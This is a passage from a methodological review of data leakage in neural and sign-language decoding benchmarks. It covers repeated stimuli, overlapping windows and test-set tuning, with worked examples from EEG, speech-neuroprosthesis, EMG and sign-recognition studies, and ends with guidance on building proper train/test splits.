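| NeuroBridge | 62.1 | 6.0 |
| LVBP | 80.0 | 14.1 |
| Ripoll and colleagues' model | 68.3 | 16.8 |

All 80 recordings belong to the test set, so averaging them is not a leak. But the high scores apply to a person who looks at the same picture 80 times, and the ranking of the best two models depends on whether the recordings are averaged. The published models were trained on averages of four showings, which put them at a disadvantage when tested on single showings. When Ripoll and colleagues retrained NeuroBridge's network on single showings with their own procedure, it reached 15.3 percent.

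The scores also come from models trained on the same person they are tested on. When Gao and colleagues trained on the other nine people instead, so that both the person and the concepts were new, R@1 fell from 55.0 to 13.2 percent.

### Choosing a model by its test score

The standard split has no validation set, so researchers must either hold out some training concepts or tune on the 200 test pictures. Du and colleagues state that they compared the network's layers on the test set. Combining the layers that did best there raised R@1 from 82.6 to as much as 90.8 percent, and letting the model also learn which parts of each image to emphasise raised it to 91.3 percent.

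They also held out 74 training concepts and used them to decide when to stop training. The scores hardly changed, and the middle layers still did best. However, they continued to use the test set to choose the layer. Tuning can't explain the gap between 55.9 and 82.6 percent, but it could easily decide the order of the leading models. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Bidirectional Biomimetic Learning for EEG-Based Visual Decoding*, report 80.5 percent when they blur the images before matching and 86.2 percent when they add noise instead. Small design choices like this change scores by more than the gaps between many published results.

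A test set of 200 pictures is also small. Each picture accounts for half a percentage point of a participant's score, and at a score of 80 percent the random error from the choice of pictures is nearly three points. Averaging over ten participants doesn't remove this error, because all ten saw the same pictures. In *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026), one participant's R@1 was 15.5 percent with 20 showings averaged and lower with all 80, though averaging more showings reduces noise and should have helped. The paper recommends against relying on R@1 alone.

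Ripoll and colleagues avoided tuning on the test set. They held out 10 percent of the training concepts, used those to choose every setting, and scored the 200 test pictures only once, after training. Because the held-out concepts were new to the model, this validation set resembles the real test, unlike a random tenth of the training trials.

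## Attention to one of two speakers: shared stories or shared recordings

Auditory attention decoding tries to determine from a brain recording which of several people talking at once a listener is following. A hearing aid that could do this could amplify the right voice. Most experiments play the same few stories to every listener, as in the story-listening studies. Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *CoupleFlow*, found that sharing stories between training and test data inflated accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points, while taking both sets from the same recordings inflated it by 16.7 to 31.5 points.

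### Two kinds of decoder

In a typical trial, a listener hears two stories at once, one from the left and one from the right, and follows one of them for 50 seconds to six minutes. Researchers cut each trial into windows of a few seconds and decode every window separately.

Slow brain activity follows the envelope of the attended voice more closely than that of the ignored one. Many decoders therefore reconstruct an envelope from the EEG and choose the speaker whose real envelope correlates better with it. The correlation is weak, between 0.07 and 0.17 for a linear decoder on the two-speaker EEG datasets, so these decoders need tens of seconds of EEG to become accurate. In CoupleFlow, Alavi and Williamson's own model, one network turns the EEG into 16 curves and another does the same for each voice. The model similarly chooses the voice whose curves correlate better with those of the EEG.

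Side classifiers predict from the EEG alone whether the attended voice is on the left or the right. Published accuracies for three recent ones, DARNet, DBPNet and ListenNet, are 95 to 97 percent from one second of EEG. Any signal that differs between left and right trials can raise their accuracy, including eye movements towards the voice.

### Stories in both training and test

Alavi and Williamson measured the effect of repeated stories in two datasets. In the KU Leuven dataset, 16 people each listened to four Dutch stories in 20 trials, and the stories recur within each listener's trials. In the DTU dataset, 18 people listened to Danish stories in 60 trials of about 50 seconds.

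They couldn't use the datasets' labels to find out which trials shared speech, because the labels were missing, inconsistent or different for each listener. Instead, they compared the envelopes of all trials in ten-second pieces, confirmed likely matches at a finer time resolution, and linked any two trials that contained the same speech. All trials connected by these links, directly or through other trials, went into the same fold. The 320 KU Leuven trials formed only four groups. In the AV-GC dataset, the experimenters had paired the podcasts differently for different listeners, so all the trials formed one group and an item-disjoint split was impossible.

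They then trained four decoders under two splits. Both held out whole trials, but only the second also kept the stories in those trials out of the training data. VLAAI is a deep network that reconstructs the envelope, and the matching network compares the EEG with each voice directly. The table shows accuracy in percent for five-second windows, where chance is 50.

| Decoder | KU Leuven, known stories | KU Leuven, new stories | Inflation | DTU, known stories | DTU, new stories | Inflation |
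|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 66.2 | 64.9 | 1.2 | 72.2 | 72.4 | −0.3 |
| VLAAI | 63.5 | 63.8 | −0.2 | 64.6 | 64.8 | −0.2 |
| Matching network | 66.5 | 65.9 | 0.6 | 69.0 | 69.1 | −0.1 |
| CoupleFlow | 74.8 | 72.8 | 2.0 | 75.5 | 75.4 | 0.1 |

Even the 2.0 points may not come from recognising stories, because the version with known stories trained on all four story groups and the other version on only three. The linear result on DTU is weak evidence either way. That decoder trains on one listener at a time, and almost every DTU passage was new to the listener, so even the trial split gave it hardly any repeated speech. The other three decoders train on all listeners together, and their training data included the test passages, heard in other people's trials.

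Repeated stories help so little because these decoders have to choose between two simultaneous voices, and recognising both stories doesn't reveal which one the listener is following. If listeners nearly always attended to the same story of a pair, a decoder that receives the audio could still exploit the repetition by learning to prefer that story and ignore the EEG. A large model could also memorise the typical EEG response to each story when people attend to it, and compare new EEG with those responses.

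CoupleFlow's design prevents it from preferring a particular story, because its score depends only on how the EEG and the voice vary together. If the EEG carries no information that varies over time, both voices score zero. Alavi and Williamson also replaced each test recording with one from another trial of the same listener, and accuracy stayed near chance, between 49.7 and 50.5 percent, for windows of up to ten seconds. The design does not rule out stored responses, but the table suggests they contributed little. The comparison covers only two datasets and one window length, and a much larger model might store more.

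### Windows from the same recording

For the second comparison, Alavi and Williamson trained two of their earlier decoders separately for each listener. They cut the trials into five-second windows that overlapped by half, then either assigned the windows to five folds at random or held out whole trials.

| Dataset | Earlier decoder | Windows from training trials (%) | Windows from new trials (%) | Inflation |
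|---|---|---|---|---|
| KU Leuven | flow | 86.4 | 55.9 | 30.5 |
| KU Leuven | envelope | 76.1 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| DTU | flow | 83.6 | 56.2 | 27.4 |
| DTU | envelope | 74.4 | 57.7 | 16.7 |
| NJU | flow | 86.0 | 54.5 | 31.5 |
| NJU | envelope | 70.1 | 50.7 | 19.4 |

Listeners attend to the same side for a whole trial, so all its windows have the same label. The EEG also has features that last for the whole trial, such as electrode contact quality, slow drifts, posture and gaze direction. A model that recognises the trial from these features can predict the label without decoding attention.

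Part of the inflation comes from duplicated data. With half-overlapping windows, the previous window contains the first half of a test window and the next one contains the second half. Each neighbour has an 80 percent chance of being in training, so for about 64 percent of test windows, every sample also appears in the training data.

The NJU rows show that such a score is weak evidence of attention decoding. The flow decoder scored 86 percent on that dataset, although Alavi and Williamson tried many ways of aligning the EEG with the audio and found no sign that it followed the attended speech. The KU Leuven rows separate the two kinds of leak. When whole trials were held out, accuracy fell to 55.9 percent even though the stories still repeated across trials.

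The side classifiers are usually tested on the held-out last tenth of every trial. This avoids the overlap, but the training and test data still come from the same trials. Alavi and Williamson tested the three published models with that split and on new stories. The table gives the range across the three models for one-second windows.

| Dataset | End of training trials (%) | New stories (%) | CoupleFlow, new stories (%) |
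|---|---|---|---|
| KU Leuven, 255-electrode cap | 99 | 41–47 | 59 |
| ESAA (Mandarin) | 85–92 | 56–60 | 63 |
| DTU | 67–75 | 51–54 | 61 |
| Fuglsang 2020 (Danish, older listeners) | 83–89 | 67–71 | 64 |

Holding out the stories also holds out the trials, so this table alone can't tell the two leaks apart. Window length gives a further clue. When a decoder follows speech, each additional second helps, and its accuracy is roughly

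Φ(κ√T),

where T is the window length in seconds, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and κ measures how much evidence a second provides. With κ = 0.27, the formula gives 61, 73 and 89 percent for windows of 1, 5 and 20 seconds. CoupleFlow's accuracies on KU Leuven were 60.5, 72.7 and 86.7. The side classifiers hardly improved between one and five seconds, as one would expect if they relied on a constant feature of the recording. They did best on the Fuglsang data, possibly because of gaze or a real difference in brain rhythms between attending left and attending right.

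### When a shared item raises the score

Item leakage inflates a score only if the model can recognise the item and the item predicts the answer. The formula from the invented example, q(1 − g), assumed that a recognised item always supplies the right label. If the remembered label is right only in a share a of cases, the score under a leaky split is qa + (1 − q)g, and the inflation becomes

q(a − g).

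For the Stanford pictures, a is 1, because a photograph of a dog's face is always an animal face. If half of the listeners follow each of two stories, a is 0.5, so recognising the stories gives no advantage over guessing. If a model recognises the trial, a is 1. With a at 1, the flow decoder's result on KU Leuven implies a q of 0.69, as if it recognised the trial in about two thirds of the windows.

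The speech model SENSE does not meet the first part of the condition because it rarely recognised a sentence. Attention decoders do not meet the second part. In Kim's encoding models, the answer to be predicted is the brain response, which the same music evokes again when it is repeated.

Whether an item predicts the answer depends on the experiment's design as well as the task. In the KU Leuven data, the story determines the attended side for each listener, so a classifier that predicts the side could benefit from recognising the story, while a decoder that compares voices could not. Holding out a story leaves only one attended side in each listener's test data, so the side task becomes meaningless. In a dataset with two Jules Verne novels, 17 people followed the left ear in every trial and 16 the right, so a side classifier can predict the answer by recognising the listener.

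### Pictures shown in blocks

The same condition explains a dispute over EEG recordings of people looking at pictures. In 2017, Spampinato and others published a decoder that identified, with 82.9 percent accuracy, which of 40 object categories a person was viewing (chance was 2.5 percent). Six people had each seen 2,000 pictures once. All 50 pictures of a category appeared in one block, and the test trials came from the same blocks as the training trials.

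Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), a different group from the one that built BrainECHO, argued in *Training on the test set?* that the decoder had recognised the blocks. With the released code and data, accuracy was even higher, at 93.7 percent. It was still 92.9 percent when the decoder received a single millisecond of EEG from a random moment of each trial, although the brain's response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds. Filtering out the slowest signals cut accuracy from about 93 to about 32 percent.

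They also recorded one new participant viewing the same pictures, once in blocks and once in random order. Without the filter, the blocks reproduced the high scores, while random order gave chance accuracy. When they then labelled each random-order trial by the stretch of recording it came from, regardless of which picture was shown, accuracy rose to the level of the original study.

Holding out whole blocks of the original data also reduced accuracy to chance, but this test is less conclusive than the random-order experiment because each person saw each category in only one block. The decoder therefore had to learn the category from other people's EEG, which is harder even without a leak.

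The dataset's makers disagreed in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They found only small slow correlations in their data, and accuracy was at or near chance both in their version of the random-order experiment and for the blank screens between blocks. They attributed the critics' results to long recording sessions and to training on one person at a time. The critics' follow-up, *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020), reports that six replications with random order and nine classifiers all ended at chance. The size of the drift in the original recordings is still in dispute, but a design that ties each category to one block can't separate drift from brain responses to the category.

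### Windows from the same patient

Medical studies often cut each patient's EEG into short segments and assign the segments to training and test sets at random. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, rebuilt two published networks to compare this random split with holding out whole patients. For both networks, the random split greatly overestimated performance on new people.

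One network had to distinguish 49 patients with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 people who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. The experiment had no repeated stimulus, but each person's five minutes of rest were divided into 150 two-second segments. Ten-fold cross-validation over segments therefore put about 135 segments from each test person in the training set. Each person had only one diagnosis, so the network could get it right by recognising the person.

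The other network detected epileptic seizures in 14 patients. Each patient's EEG contains both classes, so recognising the patient isn't enough to classify a segment. But the 47 seizures averaged about a minute each, or roughly 40 segments of 1.5 seconds, and a random split puts segments of the same seizure in both the training and test data. The non-seizure segments all came from the beginning of each patient's recordings, so slow changes over time could also help the network tell the classes apart.

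Brookshire and colleagues then surveyed 63 deep-learning studies of brain disorders and found that most had split by segment. They counted any study that used segments and didn't mention grouping them by person, so the count may include some studies that did group them but didn't report it. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, which examines attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and Parkinson's disease, cites a later case in which accuracy also fell sharply when researchers split the data by child instead of by window.

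### Neighbouring sentences in brain scores

A *brain score* measures how well a language model's internal representation of a text predicts people's brain responses to the same text. In 2021, Schrimpf and others compared 43 models and found that GPT2-XL, a model that predicts the next word, explained all of the predictable variation in one fMRI dataset. They took this as evidence that the brain also works by predicting words.

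That dataset contains responses to short passages of three or four sentences, with one brain image per sentence. The study randomly assigned sentences to training and test sets. No sentence appeared in both sets, but a test sentence usually had neighbours from the same passage in the training set. Brain images taken close together in time resemble each other for reasons unrelated to language.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a baseline that gives each sentence a set of numbers that are similar for sentences of the same passage and unrelated for different passages. The baseline contains no information about the words, yet under the random split it predicted the brain responses better than GPT2-XL. It also accounted for 81.5 percent of the variation that GPT2-XL explained in one of the dataset's two experiments and 62.7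 percent in the other. GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored best under the random split, but its middle layers scored best when whole passages were held out.

The follow-up, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), extended the analysis to more models. With whole passages, sentences or stories held out, the baseline scored zero on all three datasets of the 2021 study. GPT2-XL also scored lower than before, but still significantly above the baseline. Models that process text only from left to right no longer consistently beat those that use the words on both sides, though their advantage had been one of the 2021 study's main findings. Language models still beat simple word lists that ignore context.

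These negative results apply to three small datasets, with 10, 5 and 5 participants. The 2021 study also found that models better at predicting words predict brain activity better, and the reviewer in *Open reviews* points out that this finding has appeared in much larger samples, with 100 people in fMRI and 95 in MEG.

### Imagined speech

Shared recordings are also a concern in decoding imagined words. Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, retested three public datasets with software that stopped the analysis if a trial appeared in two sets or a held-out person appeared in training. Each dataset uses a few fixed words or phrases, so training and test can legitimately share them. The table shows the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses the strength of the EEG in six frequency bands.

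| Dataset | Task | Chance (%) | Same person, new session or block (%) | New person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 brain–computer interface competition | 5 phrases | 20.0 | 31.5 | 20.6 |
| ds003626 | 4 words | 25.0 | 27.9 | 25.9 |
| KaraOne | 4 words | 25.0 | 25.8 | 26.4 |

Adeika and Osuagwu also trained on one person and tested on another for all 482 pairings within the datasets, and accuracy was not reliably above chance for any pair. Published accuracies on the competition data reach 82.6 percent. They can't fully explain the gap, since the earlier studies also differed in their features and procedures.

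Only the competition data gave above-chance results for every participant, and accuracy barely changed under the stricter split, at 31.5 percent compared with 32.7 percent under ordinary cross-validation. This is probably because each part of the recording contains all five phrases, so recognising the part doesn't reveal the phrase. But when the classifier had to tell two phrases apart, it was right 55.8 percent of the time using slow rhythms of 8 to 13 cycles per second and 65.4 percent using 30 to 45, a range in which muscle activity is strong. Adeika and Osuagwu therefore don't count the result as evidence of imagined speech.

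Holding out a session doesn't help when every session has the same order. In ds003626, people spoke words aloud, imagined saying them or visualised them, and the condition was correlated with position in the session. The same type of classifier identified the condition in new sessions with 60.8 percent accuracy (chance was 33.3 percent), but it may simply have detected how far the session had progressed.

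One result did carry over to new people. In KaraOne, a classifier separated imagined speech from rest with 98.0 percent accuracy, but most of that accuracy came from channels that don't record brain activity. With only the scalp electrodes and windows closer together in time, accuracy was 61.0 percent. Adeika and Osuagwu then applied the classifier to the interval before the imagining began, when participants saw and heard the prompt and prepared to say it. It labelled 66.3 percent of those windows as imagined speech, compared with 61.4 percent of the windows in which people were imagining speech. The effect that remained after these controls was a change in the EEG after a prompt, with no sign that it was specific to imagined speech.

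They also ran an item-disjoint test on KaraOne, in which the classifier had to recognise speech sounds in held-out prompts. Of five sound contrasts, only the vowel "ee" succeeded, at 58.8 percent. All the prompts with that vowel were single sounds or syllables, while many of the others were whole words, and the classifier distinguished words from single sounds 83.7 percent of the time. With the words removed, accuracy on the "ee" contrast was 51.2 percent, no better than chance.

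A failure to decode means little if the method couldn't have detected a real effect. In a companion paper, *How large an effect would we have seen?* (2026), Adeika and Osuagwu added artificial signals of known size to the recordings. In ds003626, the simple classifier detected a weakening of the brain's rhythms by 0.54 microvolts, so a real effect of that size would probably have shown up. None of the decoders that use signal strength detected differences in the rhythms' timing, so imagined words could still affect timing.

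## Speech and sign systems with a fixed set of sentences

In the imagined-speech datasets, a classifier only has to pick one of a few phrases. Other systems write out whole sentences, word by word or letter by letter, but every test sentence comes from a short list they trained on. A system could therefore produce what looks like free transcription by recognising the sentence and outputting the memorised text. Researchers working with muscle signals and with sign language have also tested new sentences, so the effect of using a fixed list is known in these fields.

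### Fifty sentences read aloud

*Machine translation of cortical activity to text with an encoder–decoder framework* (Makin, Moses and Chang, 2020) reports on four women whose surgeons had placed grids of electrodes on the surface of the brain to locate the source of their epileptic seizures. The women read aloud from short lists of sentences, repeating them several times. One list had 30 descriptions of cartoons. The other had 50 sentences from a set of 460 and contained about 250 different words. Each woman supplied at most 40 minutes of training data.

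The decoder has two networks. One compresses the recording of a whole sentence into a single list of numbers, and the other turns that list into words, one at a time. During the test, the second network generated each word using the words it had already produced, so the scores don't depend on teacher forcing.

Makin and colleagues held out randomly chosen blocks, about a tenth of the data, for each test and trained on the rest. A block was usually one reading of the whole list, so the training data contained other recordings of every test sentence. The word error rate was about 3 percent for the best participant. It was below 8 percent for two of the four participants, which Makin and colleagues compare with the performance of professional transcribers.

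They also ran the control that BrainECHO lacked, training networks on random noise with the same durations as the real recordings. The error rate was about 100 percent, so the length of a sentence was not enough to identify it. A smaller weakness is that they chose the model's settings on a block from the participant with the 3 percent error rate and did not exclude that block from the final tests. They thought this was unlikely to matter because the block was only a tenth of the test data.

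Makin and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder learned the structure of its few sentences, and that its errors often contain parts of other sentences on the list, or a whole one. One model decoded "those musicians harmonize marvelously" as "the spinach was a famous singer". But they argue that the network was not merely classifying sentences. One participant had only two readings of the 50 sentences available for training, and her error rate was about 53 percent. Adding her readings of the other 410 sentences cut it by 31 percent. The extra training data also helped a second participant but not a third. Makin and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to identify words and could therefore generalise to new sentences.

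The extra sentences show that the network learned something that different sentences share, such as how brain activity reflects speech sounds. But that knowledge could simply help it recognise the 50 listed sentences more reliably. Makin and colleagues could have used their recordings to test the network on new sentences, by training it on the 410 and decoding the 50. They relied on the indirect evidence, so the 3 percent is an error rate for known sentences only.

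Later systems with implanted electrodes depend less on a fixed list. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, a woman with a similar electrode grid read single Chinese characters aloud to train the decoder, and the researchers tested it on whole sentences. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, a system predicts a speech sound every 80 milliseconds as a man attempts to speak, and language models combine the sounds into words and sentences.

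### Muscle signals from 27 people

In *Multi-Subject Pretraining Enables Short-Calibration Personalization for Closed-Corpus Surface EMG Speech Decoding*, Le, Fumagalli and colleagues (2026) used electromyography (EMG) to record the electrical activity of muscles through the skin. They placed eight electrodes on the lower face and neck of 27 people, who said 50 sentences aloud and also mouthed them, nominally three times each way.

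The researchers used the same five of the 50 sentences for testing with every person. Testing on a new person took three steps.

1. Start from a published model that had trained on 18.7 hours of EMG from one other speaker.
2. Train it further on the other 26 participants.
3. Fine-tune it on about 13 minutes of the new person's recordings, leaving out the five test sentences.

The new person's own training data therefore never contained a test sentence, but in the main analysis the other 26 people's recordings did. Each of those people could contribute four recordings of each test sentence, or about 104 per sentence in all. Le and colleagues then repeated the analysis without those recordings and scored both versions on the same 269 test trials. The table includes the character error rate, which counts wrong letters the way the word error rate counts wrong words.

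| Test sentences in other people's training data? | Character error rate (%) | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 21.7 | 31.9 |
| No | 78.6 | 99.9 |

The leak lowered the character error rate by 56.9 points and the word error rate by 68.0. All 27 participants did worse without it. The models in the second row also trained for twice as many passes through the data, which may have affected the result a little but can hardly explain a gap this large.

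Le and colleagues say in the title and text that their result is limited to a closed set, and they report both error rates in the abstract. Another of their findings needs the same caution. The character error rate fell from 74.4 percent when one other person supplied training data in step 2 to 21.7 percent when 26 did, and they take this as evidence that a larger group makes it easier to adapt the model to a new user. But adding people also added recordings of the five test sentences. With 26 people and no test sentences, the rate was 78.6 percent, slightly worse than with one person who had said them. An experiment that varies the number of people while leaving out the test sentences would show whether a larger group itself helps.

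Muscle signals may still carry enough information for open-ended speech, despite the failure on new sentences. Le and colleagues note that Gaddy and Klein, who built the published model, had already decoded open-vocabulary speech for one speaker. Gaddy and Klein's 18.7 hours of recordings probably covered far more varied speech than 50 sentences do.

### Sign language: new signers or new sentences

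Systems that recognise continuous signing from video use no brain data but face the same choice of split. They output a sequence of *glosses*, written labels for individual signs, which researchers score by word error rate. In CSL, a Chinese dataset, 50 people each signed the same 100 everyday sentences, which have a vocabulary of 178 words. One of its two standard tests uses new signers but the same sentences as in training, and the other uses familiar signers but new sentences. According to *Sign Language Translation with Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Network* (2021), the new-sentence test uses 94 sentences for training and six for testing.

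*Spatial-Temporal Multi-Cue Network for Continuous Sign Language Recognition* (2020) introduced the STMC model and collected earlier results on both tests. *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning-based Methods for Sign Language Recognition* (2020) reimplemented several published models and tested them on CSL and on a Greek dataset with 331 sentences. *Isharah-Selfie* (Hasanaath, Aljubran and colleagues, 2026) published both tests for a new Saudi Sign Language dataset with 1,493 sentences, in which 16 people filmed themselves with their phones. The table gives word error rates in percent.

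| Dataset | Model | New signers, known sentences | New sentences | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSL | HLSTM-attn | 10.2 | 64.1 | 53.9 |
| CSL | DenseTCN | 14.3 | 44.7 | 30.4 |
| CSL | STMC | 2.1 | 28.6 | 26.5 |
| CSL | GoogLeNet+TConvs | 2.4 | 64.4 | 62.0 |
| CSL | I3D+BLSTM | 2.7 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Greek | GoogLeNet+TConvs | 6.8 | 42.3 | 35.6 |
| Greek | I3D+BLSTM | 6.1 | 50.0 | 43.9 |
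| Isharah-Selfie | TLP | 55.3 | 75.9 | 20.6 |
| Isharah-Selfie | CorrNet+ | 39.8 | 68.3 | 28.5 |

The signers change as well as the sentences, so the difference does not exactly measure the inflation. New signers should make the test harder, so the effect of known sentences alone is probably larger than the difference in the table.

*A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning-based Methods for Sign Language Recognition* attributes the low error rates on CSL to the large amount of data and the small vocabulary. The new-sentence test has much the same amount of data and vocabulary size, but its error rate is about 60 points higher, so the repeated sentences must matter more. The study also calls the new-sentence test "signer-dependent", so a reader who knows that testing on new people is usually stricter could easily mistake it for the easier test.

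The ranking of models also changes. HLSTM-attn beats DenseTCN by four points on known sentences but loses to it by 19 on new ones, so a researcher who compared them only on known sentences would choose the wrong method for new ones. In the Stanford picture case, the leaky split kept the models in nearly the same order.

The new-sentence scores on CSL are uncertain because the test set has only six sentences. Each accounts for about a sixth of the recordings, however many people sign it. This uncertainty may partly explain why STMC's error rate is less than half that of the two reimplemented models, although STMC is also more elaborate and follows the hands, face and posture separately.

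More recent work uses larger datasets. *OLMD* (2025), which presents another recognition model, tests on CSL-Daily, a successor with a vocabulary of 2,000 signs, and on two collections of signing from German television weather reports. But some datasets still consist of many recordings of a few sentences. *A Signer-Invariant Conformer and Multi-Scale Fusion Transformer for Continuous Sign Language Recognition* (2025) lists FluentSigners-50, which has 43,250 videos of just 173 sentences. *A Comparative Study of Continuous Sign Language Recognition Techniques* (2024) reports a word error rate of 2.9 percent for new signers on ArabSign, an Arabic dataset, and explains that its 50 sentences did not challenge the models. The same model, TLP, has an error rate of 55.3 percent for new signers on Isharah-Selfie. Much of that gap may come from Isharah-Selfie's shaky, one-handed phone videos, but that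 dataset also has 30 times as many sentences.

Isharah-Selfie shows that a larger list doesn't remove the problem. Fewer than 1 percent of the signs in the new test sentences were missing from training, and the new-sentence models had more training videos than the others (8,356 compared with 5,997). Even so, the best model's error rate rose by 28.5 points. Hasanaath and colleagues infer that current models rely heavily on whole-sentence patterns from training. The new test sentences were also longer, averaging five signs compared with 3.3, which may account for some of the increase. The training, validation and test sets for the new-signer test have 11, 3 and 4 signers. These add up to 18, but the dataset has 16 signers, so either one of the counts is wrong or some people are in more than one set.

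### When the list is all a device needs

Someone who can't speak might get a lot of help from a device with a few dozen phrases, such as a call for a nurse or a request for water. Its designers know every phrase in advance and can record it. The device doesn't need to handle new sentences, so a test on sentences from the training data matches its intended use. By Kapoor and Narayanan's rule, the shared sentences are then no more a leak than the closed word vocabularies in the speech-retrieval studies.

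The muscle-speech study looks much better by this standard. After training on other people, the model needed only three minutes of a new user's recordings to reach a character error rate of 20.5 percent, about the same as with all 13 minutes. The new user had never recorded the test sentences, so a future user might not have to record every phrase on the list. The word error rate was still 31.7 percent, above the 20 to 25 percent that Makin and colleagues give as the limit of acceptable transcription. Le and colleagues tested only healthy speakers, in a single session with the electrodes in place, so they can't say how well the method would work for patients or from one day to the next.

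One weakness in the argument for a fixed list is that a real device also receives signals that are not on the list. Its user may cough, talk to a visitor or try a phrase that the designers left out. A test that uses only listed sentences can't measure how often such signals would make the device produce a command that nobody gave. Makin and colleagues' decoder sometimes replaced a sentence with another from its list, and such an error is hard for a listener to notice because the output is still a well-formed sentence. Adding a phrase later would also require new recordings of it, at least from other people, because the muscle-speech model got almost no words right in sentences that nobody had recorded for it.

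### Repetition to steady the signal

Another argument for repetition is that it makes weak signals easier to measure. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* attributes the failure of earlier EEG decoders partly to datasets in which each person reads a sentence only once. EEG changes from day to day with attention, fatigue and electrode position, so a single recording doesn't show which part of the signal comes from the sentence.

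The researchers therefore built COFETT, a benchmark of exact repetitions. Two people read short Chinese sentences and then silently recalled them word by word. Each person went through about 1,120 sentences four times over the first four days and 252 other sentences 16 times over the next four. A model has to predict a language model's embedding of the sentence from the EEG, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and actual embeddings, multiplied by 100. The best model, EEGPT, scored 17.1 with EEG and 6.5 with noise instead. When the researchers replaced the repetitions with new sentences without changing the total recording time, the score with EEG fell to 7.0, hardly better than noise.

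They take this as evidence that repetition is necessary to measure the sentence's trace in the EEG. But removing the repetitions also makes every test sentence new to the model. The drop from 17.1 to 7.0 could therefore come from noisier training data, the loss of familiar test sentences, or both.

In another of their experiments, the test set held the last two recordings of each of the 252 sentences, and the training set held earlier recordings of some or all of them. The score rose as the training set covered more of these sentences, but adding sentences from the first four days brought no further gain. The researchers conclude that training and test sentences must come from the same area of meaning. A simpler explanation is that the model recognises sentences it has seen in training, so other sentences don't help. Training on half of the 252 sentences and testing on the other half could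 separate the two explanations.

The EEG depended only weakly on the sentence. A measure of similarity between two recordings of the same person on different days averaged 18.3 percent when the sentence was the same and 17.7 percent when it was different. For recordings of two different people, the averages were 14.3 percent for the same sentence and 14.8 percent for different ones. Even with repeated sentences, the text that the models generated scored no better than text generated from noise (for EEGPT, a BLEU-1 of 16.2 compared with 16.0).

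The researchers estimate from a rough linear projection that EEG would need about 700 repetitions per sentence to match text as closely as translations in different languages match each other. At COFETT's pace of about 1,000 trials a day, recording all 252 sentences that many times would take one person about 175 days. The real number is probably higher, because each added repetition improves the average less.

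The accuracy of d'Ascoli and colleagues' EEG and MEG decoder rose quickly as they averaged more responses to the same word. But researchers can get this benefit without putting the same items in both training and test data, as in the standard THINGS-EEG2 test.

### Comparison with a classifier

A system that works with a closed list should at least beat a simple method that can only choose from the list. Makin and colleagues compared their network with a classifier that modeled the sequence of speech sounds in each of the 50 sentences and chose the sentence whose model best fitted the brain recording. The classifier's word error rate was about 33 percent, compared with 3 percent for the network. The network clearly extracts more information from the recording, but the comparison doesn't show that it decodes individual words. To test that, they could have kept the part of the network that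 processes the recording and replaced the part that writes the sentence with a choice among the 50 sentences. If this version also had an error rate near 3 percent, writing the sentence word by word would add little or nothing.

Le and colleagues compared their decoder with an even simpler classifier, which matches the muscle signal of a test sentence to the person's own earlier recordings and picks the closest one. The classifier chose the right sentence out of 50 in 32.6 percent of trials, where chance is 2 percent. Its character error rate was 60.3 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for the decoder.

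These figures make it possible to translate the decoder's score into a number of correct choices. Picking sentences at random gave a character error rate of 89.6 percent, including the 2 percent of lucky hits, so a wrong sentence costs about 91 percent. A classifier that picks the right sentence with probability p would then have an expected error rate of

91 × (1 − p),

which equals 21.7 when p is 0.76. The same calculation with word error rates gives 0.73. A classifier that was right in about three quarters of trials would therefore match the decoder without spelling out a single word. For the simple classifier, with p = 0.326, the formula gives 61 percent, close to the 60.3 that Le and colleagues measured.

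Choosing among 50 equally likely sentences requires log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. A sentence of nine words drawn freely from a vocabulary of 250 would take 9 × log₂ 250, about 72 bits. Real English sentences carry much less information, because grammar and meaning rule out most combinations of words, but still far more than 5.6 bits. A 3 percent error rate from a decoder choosing among 50 sentences is therefore not comparable to the same rate from a professional transcriber, who has to handle any sentence a speaker might say.

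A good closed-set score is evidence that the listed sentences can be told apart from the recordings, and that this holds for new sessions or new people if the test held those out. As with BrainECHO, the natural measure is the share of sentences identified, and researchers should report it next to the score of a simple classifier. The number of different words in the list is a poor measure of the system's vocabulary, because a system that recognises whole sentences never has to tell those words apart.

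## How to build and check a split

Sentences that appear in both training and test data are harmless in a test of a device with 50 fixed phrases, but they are a serious leak in a test of open-ended transcription. The first step in building a split is therefore to write down the claim the test should support. Researchers then name the units that must be new in the test data, give every trial a key for each unit, merge near-duplicates, assign whole groups to folds, and balance the classes. They also need to keep groups whole in the folds they use for tuning.

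### From the claim to the keys

| Claim about the model | Must be new in the test | May also occur in training |
|---|---|---|
| It tells which of 50 phrases a known user is saying | recordings, preferably a whole session | user, phrases |
| It recognises the category of any picture a known person sees | pictures | person, categories |
| It transcribes any sentence from a known user | sentences | user, words |
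| It decodes any word from a known user | words | user, speech sounds |
| It transcribes any sentence from anybody | sentences and people | words |

Splitting by a unit such as session doesn't guarantee new test stimuli, because different sessions can contain the same material. In the Gwilliams corpus, both sessions contain the same stories, and BrainECHO's BLEU-1 was 75.24 with the second session held out. In LibriBrain, the earlier release of LibriBrain100, each session is a different chapter of an audiobook. Yang and colleagues list a BLEU-1 of 6.1 and a word error rate of 101.8 percent for BrainECHO on held-out LibriBrain sessions. Only the LibriBrain test used new text, but the corpora also differ in other ways, so the gap between the BLEU-1 scores doesn't measure the inflation.

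The table of trials has one key column each for participant, session and item. For speech, the item key should come from the transcript, in lower case and without punctuation, rather than from the audio file. Storing the start and end of each trial's window in the raw recording also helps, since neighbouring windows can overlap.

### Sentences that differ by one word

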